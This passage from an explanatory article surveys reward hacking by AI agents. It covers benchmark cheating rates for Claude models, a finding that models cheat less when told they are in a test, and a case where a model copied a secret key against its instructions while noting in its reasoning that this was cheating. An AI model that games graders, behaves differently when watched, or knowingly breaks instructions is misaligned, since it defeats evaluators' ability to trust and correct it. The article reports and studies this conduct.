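Pan and colleagues' result is harder to apply. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did best in Gray Swan's test, so more capable models don't always exploit their graders more. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which kept the faulty reward fixed while the agents improved. Developers can change the training as well as the size of the model, and can try to remove the behaviour.

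Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both from Anthropic, each cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's tests, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On a different benchmark, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) found rates of about 10 percent for Fable and 30 percent for Opus.

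peralice also added one sentence to the instructions for a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7 percent of attempts instead of 34 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative, and chose a change that had seemed especially telling in earlier tests. If the result holds up, a low rate in a test may partly reflect the model's response to being tested. The CoastRunners agent would have circled in the same way whoever was watching, because it had no information about why it was playing.

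A language model also receives its task in words, which makes it harder to say that it only did what it was told. *Tmax* (2026) describes a model that was told to break a cipher by a particular method but instead copied the secret key from inside the program. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating and needed fixing, but submitted the answer anyway. The grader gave it 0. The boat's exploit, by contrast, earned a high score and broke no instruction, because the score was the only statement of the task the agent had.

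When OpenAI's agent learned to circle in CoastRunners, this affected only how it played that game. A language model uses the same network for every task, so a faulty grader for one set of coding exercises may also affect how the model behaves on tasks where the grading is sound. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.
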